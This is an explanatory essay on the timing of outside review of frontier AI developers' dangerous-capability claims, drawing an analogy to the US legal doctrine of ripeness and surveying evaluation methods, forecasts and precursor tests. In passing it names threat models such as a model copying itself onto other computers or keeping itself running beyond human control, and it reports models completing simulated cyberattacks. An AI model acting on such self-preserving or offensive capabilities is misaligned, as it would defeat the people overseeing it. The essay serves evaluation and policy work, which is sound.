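# When Claims About an AI Model's Dangerous Capabilities Are Ready for Review Before Release

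## Capability claims, the stages of a model's life, and who reviews

Developers of the most advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The company, and sometimes a government, then uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The tests take time and the model keeps changing while they run, so it matters a good deal when someone outside the company reviews the results.

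Suppose a developer is training a model and plans to release it in June. In March, its engineers notice that an unfinished version is surprisingly good at finding flaws in software, and they suspect the finished model could run a serious cyberattack. They could take this suspicion to an outside reviewer immediately, but the reviewer would have only a half-trained model and a few scores to examine. If they wait until late May, the reviewer will have something close to the final model, but perhaps only two weeks to change the release plans.

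Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general form of this problem the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey to which over 100 experts contributed. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues are writing about public policy, but the developer in March faces the same dilemma on the scale of one model and about three months.

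### What makes a claim reviewable

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. They had in mind harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some capabilities on their list, such as long-range planning, are harmless alone, and they expected the worst cases to involve several capabilities together. Company policies mostly focus on a shorter list: biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

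A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a policy or law requires new safeguards or a decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared had two levels. A model reaches "High" for biology if it gives a person with only basic training enough help, beyond that of the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At "Critical", the model could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The timing of a review therefore depends partly on the threshold, because a claim about the Critical level already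 matters during development.

A capability claim is a statement that a given model has a dangerous capability at a stated level (an ability claim) or does not have it (an inability claim). The two need different proof. One good demonstration can establish an ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. The result establishes a minimum for what the model can do, and AISI called the finding "a floor, not a ceiling". It does not establish that the released product could do the same to a guarded company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the usual safeguards against helping with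 attacks were absent.

A single failed attempt cannot establish an inability in the same way, since a better prompt or another tool might have brought success. Developers usually argue for inability claims by one of the routes described in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The easiest is to show that the new model scores consistently lower than an older one that the company already judged safe enough. The company can also try to show that the model cannot do something an attack would require, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most direct and most expensive route is to simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps.

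Whichever kind it is, a claim is reviewable when it is specific enough, and has enough testable evidence behind it, for someone other than its author to judge it. That takes six pieces of information:

- The model version, down to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training), and whether safeguards were on.
- The capability. "Cyber" is too broad, because AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another.
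- The threshold against which the author of the claim measured the model.
- The test conditions: which tools the model had, how many attempts, how much time, and how hard the testers worked to get its best performance out of it. Evaluators call this last part elicitation.
- The use that the claim covers. A model that only employees can reach is a different proposition from one that anyone can download.
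- The date, since people go on finding new ways to get more out of a model.

Take the sentence "Our new model does not pose a serious cyber risk." Nobody outside the company could do much with it. An invented version with all six pieces might run:

> As of 2 May, the checkpoint saved on 14 April, with its safeguards off, cannot take over an ordinarily defended company network without human help. Our policy requires extra protection once a model can do this. Over ten days, our security team gave the checkpoint standard attack tools and 20 attempts at each of five simulated networks, and it never got past the third of seven steps. This claim covers use by our own staff on isolated machines, not release to customers.

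This claim may still be false, but an outsider can now run 200 attempts instead of 20, argue that the simulated networks were harder than real ones, or point out that the model due in June will not be the April checkpoint.

The threshold is usually the weakest part of a capability claim. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a reviewer to decide how much help is too much. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds in its policy, on the ground that risk assessment is young and needs flexibility, whereas xAI's policy relies heavily on numbers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk levels. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from its first year, AISI set itself the goal of attaching a set of tests to each threshold and defining in advance which results would count as above it. That seems the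 right order, since a claim is very hard to review if the company chooses the cutoff after seeing the results.

### What exists to test at each stage

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Deciding when claims are ready for review requires finer divisions near the end, when developers give successively larger groups of people access to the model.

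During planning, the developer has a design, data and a computing budget but no model, so any claim about the model's capabilities is a prediction. The developer can base that prediction on tests of the previous model and of the small experimental models that come before a large training run, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend.

Pre-training is the first phase of training, in which developers feed the model huge quantities of text, images or audio. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers save checkpoints along the way, and testers can examine any of them. Engineers can also track perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). According to the Frontier Model Forum, perplexity on scientific or technical writing is informative earlier than the usual benchmarks, whose scores may mean little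 until after later training.

Pre-training produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine it with worked examples and with rewards for good answers, typically alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. This produces many candidate versions, each slightly different from the last. Developers also begin to connect the model to other software, such as tools for browsing or running code and filters that block harmful requests. A tester can examine the model alone or the whole system, and the results may well differ. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A finding about the base model can therefore be out of date before anyone outside the developer has read it.

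Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before any outside release. Employees may use it to write code or run experiments. This adds a record of what the model did on real work, which no earlier stage could supply. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know particularly little about models in internal use.

Then the developer may release the model to selected partners, such as a few customers or security researchers. Filters, account checks and monitoring should be in place by now, so testers can attack them as well as the model. Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually as evidence about a model's safety accumulates. A small release provides some of that evidence.

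Public release adds evidence from the behaviour of many users, some of whom will find applications and prompts that no tester thought of, and from reports of actual misuse. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. Users can also remove safeguards more easily, so testers should test such a model without them.

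After release, a developer may train the model further, give it web search, or let it take in longer documents. AISI counts all of these as reasons to test again. It also counts the publication by outsiders of a new way to run models as agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks using tools. The new method can let an old model do more than it could at release, even if its developer has changed nothing.

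### Testing and reviewing are separate jobs

Testing produces evidence, and reviewers judge a claim on that evidence. In the invented example, "it never got past the third of seven steps" is a test result. Whether that result puts the model below the company's threshold is a judgement, and two competent people could disagree. One might think the remaining four steps are the hard ones, while the other might think a criminal with modest skills could do them unaided.

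The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction when it defines an assessment as structured tests followed by analysis. AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. This caution is justified because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. A decision follows the judgement, for instance to release the model, delay it or add safeguards, and the people who make it are very often not those who tested or reviewed the model.

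Some bodies do several of these jobs. The US road safety agency, for example, runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets the standards that cars must meet. For AI models, the work is spread across different organizations.

### Who reviews, and what they can decide

The first reviewer is nearly always inside the company. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group reviews and approves the accounts of possible harm on which the thresholds are based. Insiders know the model best and have the fullest access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues think that nothing can substitute for their tests. The company also has the widest powers of decision, since it can change the training, hold back the release or drop the model. Nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting a release. But an internal board lacks independence from the people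 who want to release the model. To address this, the Frontier Model Forum proposes separating the assessment team from the development team and making clear who is responsible for the decision.

Outside evaluators are firms, non-profit groups or academics that a company gives access to its model. Some research whatever interests them, while others audit the model and judge whether it is safe to release. They can tell the company that its claim does not hold, and can tell the public if their contract allows it, but they cannot stop a release. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación (November 2026), notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has since given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety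 auditors.

Government institutes bring public authority and, in some fields, secret knowledge about threats. AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests leading models before and after launch and independently checks companies' claims. In its first-year report, it declined to certify any system as safe because it thought the science was too young.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards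 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's role as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

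The office is small for its remit. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. Critics quoted in the same story fear that politics could influence its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more influence and money. In either case, readers need to be able to see its reviews to rely on them.

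Unlike an institute, a regulator has legal power over the company, though how much depends on the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A regulator can then check whether a company kept its own promises, which is a narrower question than whether its model is dangerous. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would go much further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so voluntary testing may be closer to a permission requirement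 in practice than it is on paper.

Courts act only when there is a case to decide. A judge can rule on whether a company broke a legal duty or a regulator exceeded its powers, and can order either to act or to stop. Judges have to rely on evidence that other people produced, since they do not test models themselves. In the United States, they may also decline to hear a dispute that has not developed far enough to be judged, under the doctrine of ripeness.

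## How courts decide that a dispute is ready for review

American courts developed the modern ripeness test in disputes between government agencies and the people they regulate. When someone objects to an agency's rule, a judge must decide whether to hear the objection at once or wait until the agency has applied the rule to someone. A court that hears the objection too early may spend months on a problem that never arises, but waiting may force people to either obey an unlawful rule or break it and risk punishment. The Supreme Court set out its test in 1967, in a dispute about the names on medicine labels.

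### Three rulings on one day

A prescription drug often has both a brand name and a less familiar "established" name. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to print the established name in type at least half as large as the brand name, so that doctors and patients could see that many branded drugs were identical to cheaper ones. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs then issued a rule that made manufacturers print the established name every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the government had enforced the rule against anyone. They argued that the 1962 law did not authorize it.

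In *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner* (1967), the government argued that the drug companies had sued too soon. Justice Harlan, writing for the Court, disagreed. He wrote that a judge must weigh fitness, meaning whether the court can decide the question well on what is known now, and hardship, meaning the harm the parties will suffer if the court waits.

The labelling dispute was fit for decision because the only question was what the 1962 law meant. Judges could answer that from the law and its history, and the government had not tried to defend the rule on factual grounds. The rule was also final. The Commissioner had published a draft, considered comments and put the finished version into force immediately, so there was no later version to wait for.

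Waiting was a hardship because the manufacturers had to decide immediately whether to obey the rule. If they obeyed, they had to change their labels and advertisements, destroy printed stock and buy new type. If they didn't, they risked criminal and civil penalties for selling "misbranded" drugs, in an industry that depends on public confidence. The government called this mere financial expense, but Harlan did not accept that answer. The government also feared that early lawsuits would slow enforcement. Harlan pointed out that a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a rule, and that a court would refuse to suspend one if the delay would harm public health.

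The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the labelling rule was lawful, since a finding of ripeness means only that a judge may now decide the dispute.

On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967), the Court declined to decide a similar challenge from cosmetics manufacturers. Under the rule they challenged, if a company refused to let government inspectors see the factories, processes and formulae behind its colour additives, the Commissioner could stop certifying the additives. The manufacturers argued that Congress had never given the agency this power. Harlan, writing for the Court, agreed that they had raised a legal question about a final rule, but thought it was too early to answer. Nobody knew whether the Commissioner would ever order such an inspection, or what reasons he would give. Whether the rule was justified depended partly on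 those reasons, on the enforcement problems the agency faced and on how well it protected trade secrets. Waiting would also do the manufacturers little harm, because the rule did not require them to do anything in advance, and a company that refused an inspection could promptly challenge the penalty.

A third case, easily confused with this one, has the same parties with their names reversed. In *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Association, Inc* (1967), the US Supreme Court let the cosmetics industry challenge three other rules immediately. Those rules widened the definition of a colour additive and narrowed an exemption for hair dyes. They applied without any further step by the agency, and they required paperwork, scientific testing and record-keeping, with extensive penalties for companies that did not comply. The Court allowed this challenge but not the one to inspections because companies already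 had to follow these rules, while an inspection might never happen.

### When more facts would help

Thirty years later, the Court put more emphasis on facts that had yet to emerge. The US Forest Service had adopted a plan for the Wayne National Forest in Ohio that allowed logging on 126,000 acres. It expected to log about 8,000 of those acres over ten years, mostly by clearcutting. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued over the plan, which did not by itself authorise anyone to cut down a tree. The Service would first have to choose a site and a method, study the environmental effects, hear objections and make a further decision that opponents could challenge in court.

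In *Ohio Forestry Association, Inc. v. Sierra Club* (1998), Justice Breyer considered whether delay would harm the Sierra Club, whether early review would interfere with the agency's work, and whether the court would benefit from further factual development. All three factors favoured waiting. The Sierra Club could sue later, when any harm was closer and more certain. The Forest Service might revise the plan before using it. And the court would have had to assess an elaborate technical forecast, whose effects could change over time, without a specific area of forest to examine.

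Breyer recognised that other complaints could be ready much sooner. If an agency skips a legally required procedure, anyone harmed as a result can sue right away, because the claim "can never get riper". The government also conceded that the Sierra Club could have sued immediately over a plan that let motorcycles into a bird-watching area. A single document can therefore contain some claims that are ready for review and others that are not.

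The harm from waiting must also be of a kind that courts count as hardship. In 2003, in *National Park Hospitality Assn. v. Department of Interior*, the US Supreme Court found that delaying review of a regulation caused no hardship because the regulation merely told the public how the National Park Service thought a law on contract disputes applied. Courts can usually postpone reviewing an official opinion that changes nobody's obligations.

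The Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* made it less clear that judges may use this test at all. Two advocacy groups had challenged an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns, and an appeals court dismissed their suits as unripe. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the groups faced a credible threat of enforcement. *Standing*, a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Court treated ripeness and standing (the requirement that a plaintiff have suffered or face a real injury) as the same question.

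The appeals court had also relied on fitness and hardship as "prudential" grounds, meaning reasons of good judgement that the Constitution does not impose. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, dismissing a case on such grounds is in some tension with federal judges' duty to decide cases within their power. The justices found that the two groups easily satisfied the test, so they did not decide its "continuing vitality".

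This doubt is about whether a judge may turn away a case that the Constitution allows the court to hear. A testing institute or outside auditor has no equivalent duty to take every case, so it can consider fitness and hardship whatever the courts decide.

### Claims of unproven catastrophe

Nobody seriously disputed that new labels would cost money, but courts have a harder task when the alleged harm is enormous and may not be real. In 2008, a retired radiation safety officer named Walter Wagner and a Spanish science writer asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The defendants, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws, were CERN, the European laboratory that built the machine, and three American bodies, including the Department of Energy.

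Opponents of the collider also brought claims in Europe. A week before its planned start, Physics Today's *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (2008) reported that neither the European nor the American court would delay it. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported that Judge Helen Gillmor then dismissed the Hawaii suit, ruling that American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider. Two years later, Phys.org's *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010) reported another American dismissal, in a five-paragraph ruling. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) explains that CERN is immune from court action in its member states, and that the lawsuits failed on jurisdiction, not on safety.

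No judge, then, weighed the alleged danger. The legal scholar Eric Johnson tried to work out how one could. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he expected courts to see more such disputes and named "artificially intelligent machines" among the possible causes. He developed the argument in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which starts with the problem that a judge cannot check the physics. The judge also cannot simply defer to experts, because nearly everyone who understands the experiment has some connection to it. And the safety argument may depend on facts the experiment is meant to discover, such as whether space has hidden dimensions.

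Another difficulty is that a very small probability is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. A CERN physicist who co-wrote the main safety paper spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one). Suppose one safety argument in a hundred contains a serious mistake, which is roughly the highest rate Johnson cites for life sciences articles that may need retraction. The chance of a mistake is then vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, and the calculation cannot show that the risk is much below one in a hundred. The true risk may still be far lower, because a machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

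Johnson therefore proposes that judges assess the quality of the risk assessment without settling the science. They can ask who wrote it, what its writers stood to lose, how complicated the reasoning is, and how many of its assumptions were matters of judgement. They can also compare what the experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. He gives the example of the physicist Lisa Randall, who was confident that the collider was safe but warned, when writing about the financial crisis, that experts overlook unlikely events and have conflicts of interest.

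CERN does not do especially well under this examination. All five members of its safety group worked in its own theory division, and the argument for safety had changed repeatedly. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's might. A 2003 CERN report relied on black holes evaporating quickly, but a respected physicist then questioned that theory. By 2008 the case for safety rested partly on observations of old stars. Johnson reads this history as possible evidence that the physicists were working towards a fixed conclusion. It could equally show that they corrected their argument when they found flaws in it, and Johnson accepts that none of this makes the collider dangerous.

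His method seems useful for deciding how far to trust an assessment, but it is a poor guide to how large a danger is. It would also count against almost any project whose experts all work on it, even if the project is safe. A reviewer of AI models can use it as a first step. When a company reports that its model failed a test, the reviewer can ask who chose the number of attempts, whether that person's bonus depended on the launch date, and whether the sales team was telling customers that the same model was excellent at security engineering. The reviewer can then run the dangerous test safely in a simulation, which was impossible with the black hole.

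### Applying fitness and hardship to capability claims

No court appears to have applied ripeness to a claim about what an AI model can do, and there does not seem to be an established proposal to do so. What follows is an analogy, and it has no legal force. It depends on four premises:

1. **A reviewer needs a claim that has stopped changing.** The labelling rule was final. A capability claim is final in a similar sense once its author has fixed the model version, the threshold and the other details that make it reviewable, and means to act on it. Until then, it is usually better to let the developer correct its own mistakes, as the Forest Service might have done.
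2. **Some missing facts could change the answer and others could not.** More testing can overturn a claim that a model cannot carry out an attack, but not a repeatable demonstration that it can. Ability claims will therefore often be fit for review earlier than inability claims.
3. **Waiting does harm when somebody acts in the meantime.** The drug manufacturers had labels to reprint, whereas the cosmetics manufacturers could carry on as before. With a model, the reviewer should look at what people will do before the next opportunity for review, such as giving it to staff, selling access to it or publishing its weights.
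4. **A greater hardship can justify review on weaker evidence.** This premise has the least support in the cases. In *Abbott Laboratories*, both *Toilet Goods* cases and *Ohio Forestry*, fitness and hardship pointed the same way, so the Court never had to choose between them. Reviewers of AI models will often have to, because the evidence may still be poor when the release date arrives.

The developer from the first example, who has a half-trained model in March and plans to release it in June, might make several claims, not all of which are ready for review at the same time.

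| Claim | Could more facts change the answer? | What happens if the reviewer waits? | Ready for a formal finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: "This checkpoint can find serious flaws in software that our last model missed." | Not for this checkpoint, if others can repeat the result | Staff may start using it without protection | Yes |
| March: "The finished model will not be able to take over a company network." | Yes, since much of the training is still to come | Little, if a review in May is certain | No |
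| Late May: "The model we intend to release cannot take over a company network." | Possibly, with more attempts or better tools | The public gets the model in two weeks | Yes, with the remaining doubt stated |
| April: "We ran every test that our policy requires before giving staff access." | No, the company either ran them or it did not | Staff go on using a model that may have missed its tests | Yes |

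The last claim is like the claim about a skipped procedure in *Ohio Forestry*. A reviewer can check it without knowing how dangerous the model is, and waiting will not improve the answer. The check is narrow, but an outsider can make it early and with fairly little effort.

### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that ripeness is a rule for when courts should hear disputes, while an evaluation of an AI model is more like a crash test. A court's judgment binds the parties, which is a good reason to avoid giving it too soon, whereas an institute can test a model in March, publish nothing and test it again in May. This objection seems right about testing. Testers should start early and don't need a legal doctrine to decide when.

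The objection to the analogy is weaker for formal findings. If a reviewer declares in March that a model is below the threshold, the company may still be relying on that finding in June, after the model has changed. Judging a half-finished claim also takes time the reviewer could spend on a finished one. The analogy should therefore apply to the finding somebody will act on, not to the tests behind it.

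Reviewers should be careful about postponing review as the courts do, however. Harlan, in the inspection case, and Breyer both refused review partly because the challengers would have another chance. The cosmetics company could contest its suspension, and the Sierra Club could contest a particular logging project. That second chance doesn't exist once a developer has published a model's weights. Reviewers can reasonably postpone a review only if somebody has already arranged a later one, at a point when the developer can still change its plans.

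A second objection is that the comparison, even if it holds, supports the opposite conclusion. The labelling case was ripe largely because it depended on what a law meant. Capability claims are factual, so they seem closer to the inspection case, where even a legal question had to wait for facts. Harlan also defended the earlier decision in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry*, where the Court stopped a manufacturer from suing over an official's preliminary finding of probable cause to seize its product. He wrote that allowing the suit would have let the manufacturer interfere while officials were still working out the facts of a particular case. An early warning from a half-trained model resembles that preliminary finding fairly closely.

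There is no good reply to this for predictions about a model that does not yet exist. The judges in the inspection case had to wait for an inspection that only the Commissioner could order. But once a checkpoint exists, testers with the model, the tools and the money can simulate a criminal's attack on a company right away, without waiting for a real one. So if a claim is not yet fit for review, the developer and the reviewer can do something about it.

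American courts do review some technical findings. The same food and drug statute had a separate procedure for rules that rested on such findings, such as how much poisonous spray could safely remain on apples. The agency first held a hearing and built a record of evidence, and an appeals court then checked whether substantial evidence supported the result. A capability review could work similarly, with the developer's test records in place of the hearing. The reviewer would check whether those records support the claim, and would run new tests where they do not.

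The third objection is that a reviewer who applied the legal test literally would leave out most of the people at risk. Courts consider hardship to the parties, and the obvious party in a model review is the developer, which loses money with every week of delay. If the developer is wrong that its model can't do something dangerous, such as help carry out a cyberattack, most of the victims will be people who have never heard of the review.

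Lawsuits would not easily fill that gap. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, found that members of the public have almost no way to challenge dangerous experiments by US government agencies. Sovereign immunity, the rule that people cannot sue the government without its consent, blocks most suits. The main exception for injuries lets people claim money after the damage but does not let them get a court order to stop the experiment beforehand. Private AI companies do not have that immunity, but none could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions, so the threat of paying damages is a weak substitute for review before release.

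The reviewer can deal with part of this problem by counting harm to outsiders as hardship. The labelling case offers a modest precedent, since Harlan thought that danger to public health would be a reason not to suspend a rule. But Johnson points out that a one-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths is equivalent, on average, to 100 certain deaths. If the reviewer counts such a risk in full every time, hardship will outweigh fitness for every model at every stage, and no claim will ever be considered too early to review.

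It makes more sense to count only the extra risk from waiting until the next review. That extra risk may be close to zero for a checkpoint on an isolated machine, however dangerous the finished model might become, but it could be nearly all of the total risk for a model whose weights go online tomorrow. Somebody still has to estimate it on behalf of people who take no part in the review. A public institute has that duty more naturally than an auditor paid by the developer, so an auditor's contract would need to state it.

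## What can be tested at each stage before release

To judge whether a claim is ready for a finding, a reviewer needs to know what the tests available at each stage can establish. Later tests usually establish more than earlier ones, but some claims remain unsettled even when the model is finished.

### Before training: forecasts from other models

In 2023, researchers who wanted governments to regulate advanced AI argued that nobody could reliably predict which models would have dangerous capabilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said much the same about predicting what a new model will be able to do: "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us" (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart, *Declare and Justify*, 2024).

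Developers had more success in predicting a model's loss, which, like perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text. They use a formula known as a scaling law, most commonly this one:

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. Developers estimate the other five values from small models. As the model and its data grow, the loss falls towards E.

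Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. The law held, but only after a long search for the best training settings. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models.

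Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show what the model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 standard test tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, or jumped suddenly. A sudden jump is the worst case for safety because it can't be predicted from small models' results. Minor changes to a test could also alter the pattern. On one set of common-sense questions, scores improved predictably in one research group's results but not in another's, which used fewer answer choices.

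Models trained on the same data seem to have the same capabilities once they reach the same loss, a regularity that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 work. A developer could use it to predict that a new model will match an older one with equal loss. This is less useful for a model meant to outperform all its predecessors, which is the kind that most needs review.

Other forecasters leave out loss and extrapolate from the release dates of earlier models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They then used the rating to predict the model's score on a particular test. On past data, the forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points (a root-mean-square error of 0.095), and the best of their six methods missed by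 about eight. However, some of these forecasts were for only two months ahead.

Their forecasts included scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. By January 2026, they expected the best models to solve 55% of the challenges with simple tools and 66% with the best published tools. Their best guess for when models would reach 90% was December 2026, and they thought it very unlikely before April of that year.

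Progress was faster than forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved about 100% of Cybench, though with 30 attempts at each challenge. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model) for a later Claude model, gives single-attempt scores on 35 of the 40 challenges. Opus 4.6 solved all of them and the older Opus 4.5 solved 89%. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed the five missing challenges, it would have scored about 78% overall, 12 points above the higher forecast for January, when it was already available. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate progress because it ignored new techniques that let models reason for longer before answering.

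AISI had similar trouble. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling about every eight months, and it later revised that estimate to 4.7 months. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then far above both trend lines, but nobody could say exactly how far because the models had reached the tests' upper limit.

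When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to set an upper limit on the time horizon OpenAI's models could reach within six months, instead of predicting a single value. It assumed growth at the fast end of past rates and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similar models privately. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for the two dangers it was studying: a tenfold speed-up of AI research and a model that keeps itself running beyond human control.

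This is an unusually clear early inability claim, with a company, a date, a measure and a limit. It is conditional on OpenAI making no algorithmic breakthrough and no exceptionally large increase in computing power. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about this condition and did not verify them. A reviewer could have checked METR's arithmetic immediately, but not whether the condition would hold until April. A forecast like this is a good reason to schedule a test or tighten security early, but it is too weak to support a finding that a model that has not yet been trained will be safe.

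### During training: checkpoints and precursors

Once training is under way, testers can test the model itself before it is finished. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training, which would not refuse dangerous requests. Some checkpoints did better on tests of biological and chemical weapons, and others on tests of cyberattacks or independent work. Anthropic used the highest score from any checkpoint in its assessment. This seems a sensible precaution, since a lower score on the final version may only mean the ability has become harder to bring out.

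An early result can also be much too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that some outside tests of Mythos Preview had used an early checkpoint, which was about as good at cyber work as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave selected partners the April version, which was much stronger. People who cited the early tests to argue that Mythos was overhyped were right about the checkpoint, but outside users were not going to get that version.

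Developers therefore look for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Suppose the developer with a half-trained model in March worries that the finished model could take over a company network. It chooses the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack as the precursor, and tests a checkpoint for it every few weeks. The March checkpoint fails, so the developer claims that the model will not be dangerous before the next test.

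Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind claims about future models. Three of them matter most here.

The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous capability. If the model can get into the network by tricking an employee into revealing a password, it doesn't need to turn a flaw into an attack, and it could become dangerous without passing a test of that skill.

The testers must also have elicited the precursor adequately. The checkpoint may already be able to write a working attack but fail the test because its instructions were poor or it lacked a tool that a criminal would have. The testers would then miss the warning sign.

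Finally, the training compute between the appearance of the precursor and the appearance of the dangerous capability must be greater than the compute the developer uses between tests. If a model fails a test for the precursor, that shows at best that the precursor has not appeared yet. It could appear right after the test, and the next test must still come before the dangerous capability does. Suppose the developer tests after 40% and 60% of training, and the precursor appears at 45%. If the dangerous capability appears at 70%, the second test gives a useful warning. If it appears at 55%, the developer discovers both at the 60% test, and the model has been dangerous since 55%.

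The developer's claim needs all three assumptions. If any is false, the model can fail every precursor test and still become dangerous before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently give a rigorous justification for the first or the third. They accept that some abilities very probably come in order, such as basic programming before the ability to write complicated code with a hidden back door. But the same underlying improvement may produce a precursor ability and a dangerous one at the same time.

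However, some evidence suggests that an ability can be forecast before it appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes tests on saved checkpoints from five series of small language models, with 70 to 410 million parameters. The tests tracked the ability to copy a sequence from earlier in the text, along with a possible precursor, a pattern inside the model that links each piece of text to the one before it. At one checkpoint, the copying measure was only 0.022, but the precursor had already reached about ten times its usual level. By the next stage, the copying measure had risen to 9.7. The precursor gave an earlier warning than the best possible alarm based on loss in four of the five series, and it never came too late.

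So precursors can work, at least in small models and for an ability whose development researchers already understand. Researchers lack that understanding for most dangerous capabilities. Even in this favourable case, the researchers' preregistered prediction was wrong, and they had to replace their definition of the jump after it failed on one odd result.

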